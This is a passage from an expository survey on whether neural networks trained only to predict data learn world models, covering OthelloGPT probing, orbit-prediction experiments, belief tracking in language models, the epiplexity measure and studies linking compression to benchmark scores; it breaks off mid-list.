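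The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the team fixed the unit at its positive extreme, the network produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it mostly produced complaints. But the network did worse than older methods at rating how similar two descriptions of pictures were. Radford and colleagues suspect this was because they had trained it only on product reviews.

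### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Othello is a harder test because its state is a whole board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square just played, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training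 data.

To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with at least 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

They then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

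Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding, in which the network labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, and adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board.

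However, Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the complete board, so it must be able to find them without the complete board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Lin and others had identified neurons that each detect a pattern of discs that makes a particular move legal. The network may therefore be closer to a large collection of local rules than to a compact program for Othello.

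The choice of training games also affects what a network learns. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, and 5 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later study by Vafa and others in which a network trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not show this inconsistency. Experts reach a narrow range of positions, so a network can probably predict their games quite well from familiar sequences, while random games offer fewer such shortcuts.

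### Reading a state and using it

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a state, but not that the network uses it, and sometimes the probe itself computes much of the answer. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) used simple stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe on the language model Qwen2.5-7B located the objects correctly 42 per cent of the time. Liu then built a decoder that read where each person was and who held each object, tracked both from sentence to sentence, and applied the rule that a held object moves with its holder. It was right 98 per cent of the time. The activations were the same in both cases, so how much information a model appears to contain depends on how much reasoning the researcher builds into the decoder.

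A network can also hold information that has no effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but changing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them did affect the answer, although probes found little there. Similarly, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe of the last layer found the right answer in 74 per cent of cases where the model had given a wrong one.

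Editing experiments address this problem, and the Othello network passes them. But they show only that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Link 4 of the sufficiency argument requires a network to use its world model on new tasks as well.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, designed a test of this. It examines a network's inductive bias, the kind of function the network settles on when the data leave several open. In its simplest form, the test works like this:

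1. Postulate a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Toss a coin for each state and give every input that leads to that state the same label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on 100 labelled examples, and record the labels it gives to other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of coin tosses.

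The network can't know how the coin landed for a board it hasn't seen, so accuracy is not the point. But if it sorts games by their boards, two games that reach the same board should get the same label every time, while games that reach different boards should agree only by chance. Two scores measure this:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

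Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m̂_D is the network after fine-tuning on dataset D. The paper rescales both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every game the same label would get a perfect score on the first and fail the second.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits would also learn the force that explains them. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to many other problems.

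They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

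Under Newton's laws, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The team fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar states.

Next they fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The true law is

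$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the cosines mean little. The formula's change from sample to sample matters more. When applied to a simple method that was given the true states, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law all five times.

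To make this comparison fair, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The network can't infer a light planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass affects the force on the planet but has almost no effect on the orbit. Within a system only the distance varies, so two examples are enough for anyone who knows the law to calculate the other forces.

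### Othello and the lattice

Vafa and colleagues ran the simple version of the test on two other worlds. In the lattice world, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. With five positions, all five types of network they trained always predicted legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For Othello, they used openings of up to ten moves. They also fine-tuned the networks to answer three new questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs than white on the edge squares. The table compares networks with and without pretraining. (Mamba-2 is a newer type of network that, like an LSTM, updates a memory as it reads.)

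| Network | R-IB | D-IB | More discs (% correct) | Top or bottom half (% correct) | Edge squares (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 96.7 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 99.6 |
| Mamba-2, no pretraining | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 96.9 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

Training to predict moves made both networks better at all three questions, which is good evidence for link 4. But it didn't improve the transformer's scores on the inductive bias probe, and it lowered one of them. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks, and report correlations with absolute values between 0.46 and 0.97. When the correlations with accuracy are recalculated from their published scores, they have the same sizes but are negative. Across the ten networks,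 better probe scores went with worse accuracy, though much of this pattern is due to one untrained network with an extreme score. The probe does detect that the networks fail to sort games neatly by board, but it is a poor predictor of how useful their pretraining will be.

The networks seem to sort games partly by which moves are legal next. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was more likely to give two boards the same label if they did. When the team fine-tuned a network to draw the board, the network often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. As the previous section explained, a perfect predictor has to distinguish boards that allow the same moves, because the games can continue differently. But a network can retain that information and still generalize mainly according to what it needs to predict the next move.

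### How the same kind of network learned Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had only partly learned this. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without reliable distances, the network can't calculate a force that depends on them.

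They changed three things in a simplified version of the problem, with one planet per system:

- They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points had similar inputs.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up as the network continued an orbit, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They varied how many past positions the network could see.

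The third change, to the number of positions the network could see, affected which kind of physics it learned. With only two positions, the network learned something like Newton's account, and a linear probe recovered the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, it learned something like Kepler's account. The R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998.

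A standard approximation shows why two positions encourage the network to learn forces:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and only the last requires physics. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to calculate the acceleration.

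Defenders of the sufficiency argument can cite this result. A general-purpose transformer learned the forces from prediction alone, without anyone building the law of gravity into it, so the earlier failure was not a limit of prediction itself. The ellipse is also a true description of the orbit. Because every sun in this dataset has the same mass, the ellipse and the planet's position on it determine the force.

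The network that fitted ellipses had a lower prediction error than the one that learned Newton's law, so anyone choosing between them by loss would have picked the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity. They conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. An ellipse fitted to past positions also can't be used to predict what would happen if a second star passed by.

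The reply answers only part of the original challenge. The sun's mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' simulations, so two positions would not have been enough, because position and velocity alone don't reveal how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues also looked for forces with linear probes, which can't show whether the network would use those forces on a new task.

### Evidence from large language models

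Large language models contain many representations of this kind. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2 encodes map locations and dates linearly, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for the positions of objects in a described scene, and uses interventions to check that the models use these representations. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Anthropic's researchers found that its model Claude tracks how far along a line it is to predict the line break.

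The most detailed work is on how models track what characters in a story believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. The model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To say what someone believes is in a container, it first finds which drink goes with that person and container, then looks up the drink's name.

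The team tested this by copying activations from one story into another. In one example, the correct answer was coffee. Copying activations from the middle layers changed the model's answer to beer, the other drink in the same story, although beer was not the answer to either story. Copying from later layers changed it to tea, the other story's answer. The middle layers therefore carried a pointer to a drink, not the drink itself, and a table of familiar phrases would not behave this way.

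The mechanism language models use to track outdated beliefs may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied stories in which someone looks away while an object moves and so has an outdated belief about where it is. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same components responded to an outdated belief, an outdated photograph and a copy of a program variable that no longer matched the original. A signal taken from the photograph task changed the model's answers about beliefs at least as strongly as one taken from the belief task.

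Link 4 requires this kind of reuse, but the reuse weakens the claim that the model has a special representation of human minds. The ability can also be brittle. Sahin and colleagues cite a test with stories selected to be difficult, on which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent.

These models had all been post-trained, so their abilities may not come from prediction alone. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested base models by comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong statements about where an object ended up in a short story. Accuracy rose from 54 per cent for a model with 70 million parameters to 90 per cent for one with 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. Post-training made models better at answering questions about the stories, but not at this comparison. The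 ability to track objects in these stories therefore seems to come from pretraining, though the experiment doesn't show how the models do it.

### How far the toy results carry over

The toy experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly and still generalize in ways that do not depend on the state of its world. Language models could have the same weakness. Human writing also resembles championship games more than random ones, because people write for a purpose and do not describe most possible situations.

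But the orbit network was trained only on coordinates, while a language model is also trained on textbooks and worked problems that discuss forces directly. Representing forces in a usable form helps it predict those pages. A language model also has to cover thousands of subjects with the same parameters, which should favour mechanisms it can reuse, such as the one for outdated beliefs and photographs. There is less pressure to reuse mechanisms in a network trained on a single small world.

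Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the remaining values. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models had been trained on text about physics. The models may have failed to identify the quantity, or identified it but failed to calculate it. The team could not run the full inductive bias probe because they could not fine-tune the companies' models.

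## What a learner with limited computation can extract from data

A network can predict orbits almost perfectly by fitting ellipses, without learning the force that causes them. Classical information theory does little to describe what such a network has learned, because neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity accounts for how long it takes to find or use a pattern.

Both measures ignore limits on the learner's computation. These limits matter for the output of pseudorandom generators, which can be easy to compress but hard to predict. If a generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits, the string is almost all pattern by both measures. But any feasible learner has a loss of about one bit per bit, about the same as guessing at random, however long it trains.

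Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures of information that depend on how much computation the learner can afford.

### Structure and randomness for a given learner

Their definition starts from the two-part description length, which counts the model as well as the data. They admit only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total:

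$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here X is the whole dataset, |P| is the program's length in bits, and 𝒫_T is the set of programs that can both generate such data and calculate the probability of any given dataset within the limit. The length of the chosen program P* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures the structure this learner can use. The expected code length of the data under P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the learner.

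Suppose, for example, that only three programs can model a dataset of a million bits:

| Program | Its length (bits) | Data, given the program (bits) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | short |
| Recognize recurring patterns | 20,000 | 600,000 | moderate |
| Recompute the data from a seed | 500 | 1,000 | very long |

A learner with very little time has to treat the bits as coin tosses, and the data's epiplexity is 100 bits. With moderate time, the pattern program gives the smallest total, and epiplexity rises to 20,000 bits. With unlimited time, it falls to 500 bits. The data contain the most structure for a learner that has enough time to find patterns but not enough to recompute everything.

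For the pseudorandom string, Finzi and colleagues proved that time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and epiplexity close to a small constant, for any learner whose running time grows no faster than a power of the string's length. (As before, this assumes that such generators exist.)

In the blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, kothasuhas considers all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can produce them by trying every possible string and keeping those that pass the check. A learner without time for that search would probably need a much longer program, containing pieces of mathematics that help with many theorems.

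The team proved only that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is a very slow rate. The claim that real data contain a lot of structure depends on measurements.

### Estimating structure from a training curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search over neural networks of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time. Storing the weights directly would overstate what a network has learned, because a huge network trained on ten sentences still has huge weights. They describe the training process instead. Their simpler estimate uses prequential coding and subtracts the data's code length under the finished network:

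$$S \approx \sum_i \left(\ell_i - \ell_i^{\text{final}}\right)$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on token i just before the network trained on it, and the other term is the finished network's loss on the same token. On a graph of loss against training tokens, this is the area under the curve and above its final value. Coin tosses give almost no area because the loss never falls. A string that repeats "01" gives little because the loss falls at once. A large area requires a loss that keeps falling for a long time. The final loss per token, multiplied by the size of the dataset, gives the time-bounded entropy.

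Chinchilla's loss above its final level, added up over training, comes to 11 gigabytes. By this rough estimate, about 2 per cent of the information in its training data was structure it could learn.

The estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one code length from another, and either could be longer than necessary, so the difference could be too high or too low. It also relies on the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, which, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, doesn't hold in general when programs have a time limit.

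Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a code that avoids both problems. A teacher network trains on real data while a student network trains only on text that it generates itself:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate texts, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
2. The teacher picks a candidate, by a rule that makes its picks follow the teacher's own distribution.
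3. The student trains on that text, and the code records only its number.

If the networks agree, almost any candidate will do, and recording its number takes very few bits. The number of bits grows with the KL divergence between the networks. Anyone with the student's starting state and the list of numbers can rebuild the trained student, so the list is a description of it. In tests on networks with 100 million parameters, this code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code for data and model together. The area under the loss curve is typically several times larger than the new code's length, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two measures mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both measures include what a network learns early and later forgets.

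### Computation can create something to learn

Finzi and colleagues apply these measures to three apparent paradoxes. Each involves a principle that holds for a learner with unlimited computation but is misleading for real learners. One of these principles is that deterministic computation can't create information. Running a program on data adds at most the program's length to the data's Kolmogorov complexity, and nothing to its entropy. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that fit in a few hundred bytes and ended with a network of tens of millions of parameters.

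They tested the principle on elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The team trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps:

- Rule 15 produces repeating patterns. The loss quickly reached its minimum, so the data had little structure and little randomness.
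- Rule 30 produces chaos. The loss did not improve, so the data looked entirely random.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly, which indicates a lot of structure.

The three rules are equally short and take the same time to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time determines how much a learner can extract from its output. This helps explain how synthetic data can improve a model even when a program generates them from data the model has already seen. Computation can make the consequences of known facts easier to learn, but it can't supply an independent fact, such as the result of an election that the original data don't cover.

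### The order of the data matters

Entropy also doesn't depend on the order in which a learner sees two parts of the data. But the order can matter to a learner with limited time, as it did for the source that printed its seed last. Finzi and colleagues proved that order matters for one-way functions that scramble strings without losing information, and saw the same effect in an experiment with eight steps of rule 30. A transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the later row from the earlier one, but not in the reverse direction.

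Their main experiment used chess games from the website Lichess. One set of networks trained on the moves of each game followed by the final board position, and another trained on the final position followed by the moves. A network given the moves first can compute the final position by playing them through, but one given the position first has to infer how the game could have reached it. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters, and the teachers trained on 5 billion characters.

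Putting the board first gave higher loss but also higher epiplexity. With little computation, the two orders gave similar results, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns common to both.

The team then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter network from each set on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. One was solving difficult chess puzzles, and the other was sorting positions into nine classes by how far ahead White or Black was, as judged by the chess program Stockfish. The networks did about equally well on the puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at judging positions, even though its training loss had been worse.

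The authors think the board-first network did better on the judging task because inferring the moves requires a richer representation of the board. But the format of the tasks may also have helped. In the judging task the board comes before the answer, as in board-first training, whereas the moves-first network had never had to predict anything from a completed board. The puzzles consisted of move sequences, and the board-first network had no advantage on them. The experiment is good evidence that ranking two networks by loss can give the wrong order, but weaker evidence that the amount of structure was the reason.

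### A model can learn what its source never used

Training on loss pushes a model to match the distribution of its data, but the model can still learn things that played no part in producing the data, because predicting data is often much harder than producing them. A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work from the clues to the murderer. Finzi and colleagues quote an earlier version of Sutskever's example to make this point.

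They built a simple equivalent. Each example contained a table of the odds of moving from one of eight symbols to another, followed by 512 symbols drawn using those odds. The program that generated the data only had to look up the odds, but part of the table was hidden from the network, which had to estimate the missing odds from the symbols it had seen so far. The network's final loss matched the best achievable by looking up the visible odds and estimating the rest. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when the network had all of it or none, because the network needed both methods only when it had part of the table.

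Prediction can require new concepts as well as new methods. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. These rules produce stable blocks, shapes that blink, and "gliders" that travel across the grid.

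A learner with enough time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times. One with less time can still do much better than guessing if it recognizes the gliders and blocks, knows how fast each kind moves, and has learned what happens when they collide. This requires a longer program, which has to describe many objects that are not in the rules. Larger grids have more patterns worth knowing, so the difference in length between the two programs should grow with the size of the grid.

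Finzi and colleagues have not proved this for the Game of Life, but they ran a similar experiment with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others wrote out the row at every fourth step on the way. With limited computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as computation increased. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and both epiplexity and the total description length dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to these networks having learned the rule itself, while the direct ones relied on a growing stock of patterns. That fits the measurements, but description lengths alone can't show which patterns a network uses.

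### Text and images

Developers have found that pretraining on text helps with a wider range of tasks than pretraining on images. Finzi and colleagues suggest this is because text contains more structure that a network can learn, which they call epiplexity. They compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures, with one token per character or pixel, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The pictures had the most information in total but the least structure, since over 99 per cent of that information was random detail such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

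They also derived a formula for estimating epiplexity from published scaling laws. With the constants they list, it gives these amounts for a trillion tokens of each kind, for a transformer that can be as large as necessary:

| Data | Structure (gigabytes) | Randomness (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 11 | 333 |
| Images, as learned tokens | 1.7 | 600 |
| Video, as learned tokens | 0.9 | 208 |
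| Images, as raw pixels | 0.6 | 416 |

Both image rows are for 32 × 32 tokens per picture. A learned token stands for a patch of an image or a short piece of video. The figure for text uses the original Chinchilla constants. The corrected constants reduce it to about 9 gigabytes, still far above the others. Converting pixels into learned tokens nearly triples the structure per token, probably because it removes fine detail and leaves more of what the picture shows. A token of text covers several characters, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but text also ranked first in the smaller experiment, where each token was a single character.

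### Consequences for the sufficiency argument

Epiplexity measures the structure a network has to learn from data, while final loss measures only the randomness that remains. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compared 26 small programs by pretraining networks on each program's output, fine-tuning them, and measuring how well they predicted Wikipedia text. Higher epiplexity went with better prediction (rank correlation 0.64 in absolute value), but final loss on the program's output had almost no relation to prediction quality (0.08). Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs.

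Two networks can reach the same loss on the same data but contain different amounts of information. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks could be described in fewer bits than smaller ones that reached the same loss. A dataset with higher epiplexity offers more to learn, but more bits in the model are not always better, because a network that reaches the same loss with fewer bits may have learned a simpler explanation of the data.

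A learner with limited computation also cannot infer some of the causes of text. A web page may contain an encrypted message produced from a readable sentence and a key, and no feasible amount of training will let a network predict it. Less extreme cases can be just as infeasible. When Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of rule 30, the computation needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the network had to try every combination. The minimum loss that researchers fit to scaling curves may therefore be partly due to patterns that no practical network can find. Goldberg and colleagues note that learning arbitrary sources is intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures, though narrower tasks are more likely to be feasible. Learning to predict most human writing is presumably one of the feasible tasks, since people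 write to be understood.

The same limits give link 3 some support that Solomonoff's theory could not. An ideal predictor might account for human writing by simulating physics from a short description of the universe. Real networks can't do that, so they have to find regularities that take less computation to use. Beliefs, goals and grammar are good candidates because they help to predict so many sentences. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that a language model learns concepts people would recognize. The useful regularity that takes the least computation may be a narrow one, such as the ellipse in the orbit experiment.

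Finzi and colleagues also stress that a large amount of structure doesn't guarantee transfer to new tasks. Epiplexity counts bits of structure "irrespective of its content", and a network that has learned everything about colliding gliders may have learned nothing that helps with contract law. Link 4 depends on which structures a network learns, and epiplexity can't distinguish them.

Direct tests on language models have so far found a modest relationship between epiplexity and performance on other tasks. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of five types of text. Epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks, though with only five data points. They then built a method that repeatedly chooses the training text expected to add the most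 epiplexity. With models of 1.3 billion parameters, it scored an average of 43.3 per cent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 for the best earlier selection method and 42.2 without selection. At 124 million parameters, it led the earlier method by only 0.1 points. On an older collection of text, Su and colleagues found that training on ordinary web pages alone beat the earlier selection method.

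## How closely compression tracks benchmark scores

Few researchers have tested whether epiplexity predicts ability, but many have tested whether loss does. If link 4 holds, models that compress text better should also score higher on downstream tasks. In the best-known test, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well 31 public models compressed recent text with how well they scored on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For the general-purpose models, average bits per character and average score had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would put every model on a falling straight line. Within each of these three areas, the correlation was about −0.95. A straight line fitted to the overall results missed a model's average score by about 3 percentage points.

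Each choice in the design made the comparison fairer but also narrowed what it covers:

- The team used about 100 million characters each of web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, all from between June and October 2023. The models were unlikely to have read such recent text, but it came from the same areas as the benchmarks.
- They limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context. A model that can look further back compresses better, but the benchmark questions are too short to benefit from this. The results therefore don't cover work on long documents.
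- They tested only base models, because post-training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. This leaves out the chatbots and agents that people actually use.
- They left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise. The line therefore doesn't show how an ability first appears.

The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the benchmark, as when the team compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. If compression measured one general ability, the choice of text should make little difference. The result better fits the narrower claim that models which are good at predicting mathematics papers are also good at solving mathematics problems.

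Scores can also rise without better compression. Three Qwen models did better on the mathematics benchmarks than the line predicted. They assigned unusually high probabilities to the benchmarks' text, a sign that it was in their training data, so Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics correlation.

### A test on models of 2026

Tan, Li and Shen (2026) repeated the comparison in *Uncheatable Eval*, using 80 base models of up to 36 billion parameters and text published in July 2026. The best compressor, Gemma-4-31B, reduced the text to 6 per cent of its original size on average, or about half a bit per byte. They compared compression with only one benchmark, MMLU. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, was −0.88 for scientific papers and code, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.78.

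The choice of text mattered less this time. The correlation with MMLU was −0.87 for all 14 types of text together, and between −0.85 and −0.88 for each of the nine technical types alone. Models that compress one type well usually compress the others well too. When Tan and colleagues removed this shared component, they found that models unusually good at compressing scientific papers were also good at code, and models unusually good at news were also good at fiction, but skill at code was unrelated to skill at news. So there seems to be a large general factor, with some specialization.

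### A line or a curve

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the relationship between compression and benchmark scores is linear. They saw no clear relationship when they plotted newer code models on the three programming benchmarks that Huang and colleagues had used. They suspected that the scores were unreliable, because base models often answer in the wrong format or leave a placeholder where the code should be, and some were pretrained on questions like those in the benchmarks.

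The team therefore briefly trained every model on at most 4,995 extra examples, meant to teach the answer format without adding knowledge. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. The team then tested the models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. The logarithm of the combined score fell linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956. The typical error of this fit was 0.057. A straight line fitted to the scores themselves had a typical error of 0.115, but the two errors may not be in the same units. Individual tasks fitted the curve less well than the combined score.

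If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only the end of this curve, where a short stretch looks straight. A third candidate is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts flat, steepens and levels off. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) fitted a sigmoid to MMLU scores, using losses calculated from a scaling law instead of measured ones.

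The three shapes are hard to tell apart over a short range but soon diverge. Suppose a model that needs 0.6 bits per character scores 20 per cent, and one that needs 0.5 scores 30. The table extends each shape from these two points, with a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100:

| Bits per character | Straight line (%) | Constant factor (%) | Sigmoid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
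| 0.4 | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 68 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 101 | 68 |

A score that kept growing by a constant factor would eventually pass 100 per cent, so that curve has to flatten somewhere. A sigmoid resembles constant-factor growth at its lower end and a straight line in the middle, so the studies may have measured different parts of one curve. None of them can show how much ability the last possible savings in bits would bring, and the sufficiency argument depends on that. The rank correlation from 2026 doesn't help here, because any falling curve would produce it.

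### Whether model size explains the correlation

Across the 80 models that Tan and colleagues tested, a curve based only on the number of parameters accounts for 91.5 per cent of the variation in compression. Size could improve compression and benchmark scores separately, which would make compression just an indirect measure of size. To test this, researchers have to compare models of different sizes that have the same loss.

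In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted score against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one stopped early if their losses were equal. Another 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

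This is a good answer to the sceptic because, within one training setup, model size seems to affect benchmark scores only through loss. But all these models learned from the same text, so the experiment can't show whether models trained differently to the same loss would have the same abilities.

### Laws that convert one loss into another

Loss-to-loss laws can test this, because they describe how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and found that this formula fits well:

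$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E_{\text{train}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

L_train is the model's loss on text like its training data, and E_train is the lowest value it can reach. L_test is the same model's loss on other data, which for a benchmark question is the text of the right answer. E_test is the test loss that would remain after unlimited training on the original data, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula is a shifted power law, meaning a power law with E_train and E_test subtracted from the corresponding losses.

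The exponent κ determines when the gains arrive. Set K to 1 and suppose the training loss starts 1 nat above its floor:

- If κ is 0.5, the first 0.1 nats of improvement reduce the test loss by 0.05, and the last 0.1 nats reduce it by 0.32.
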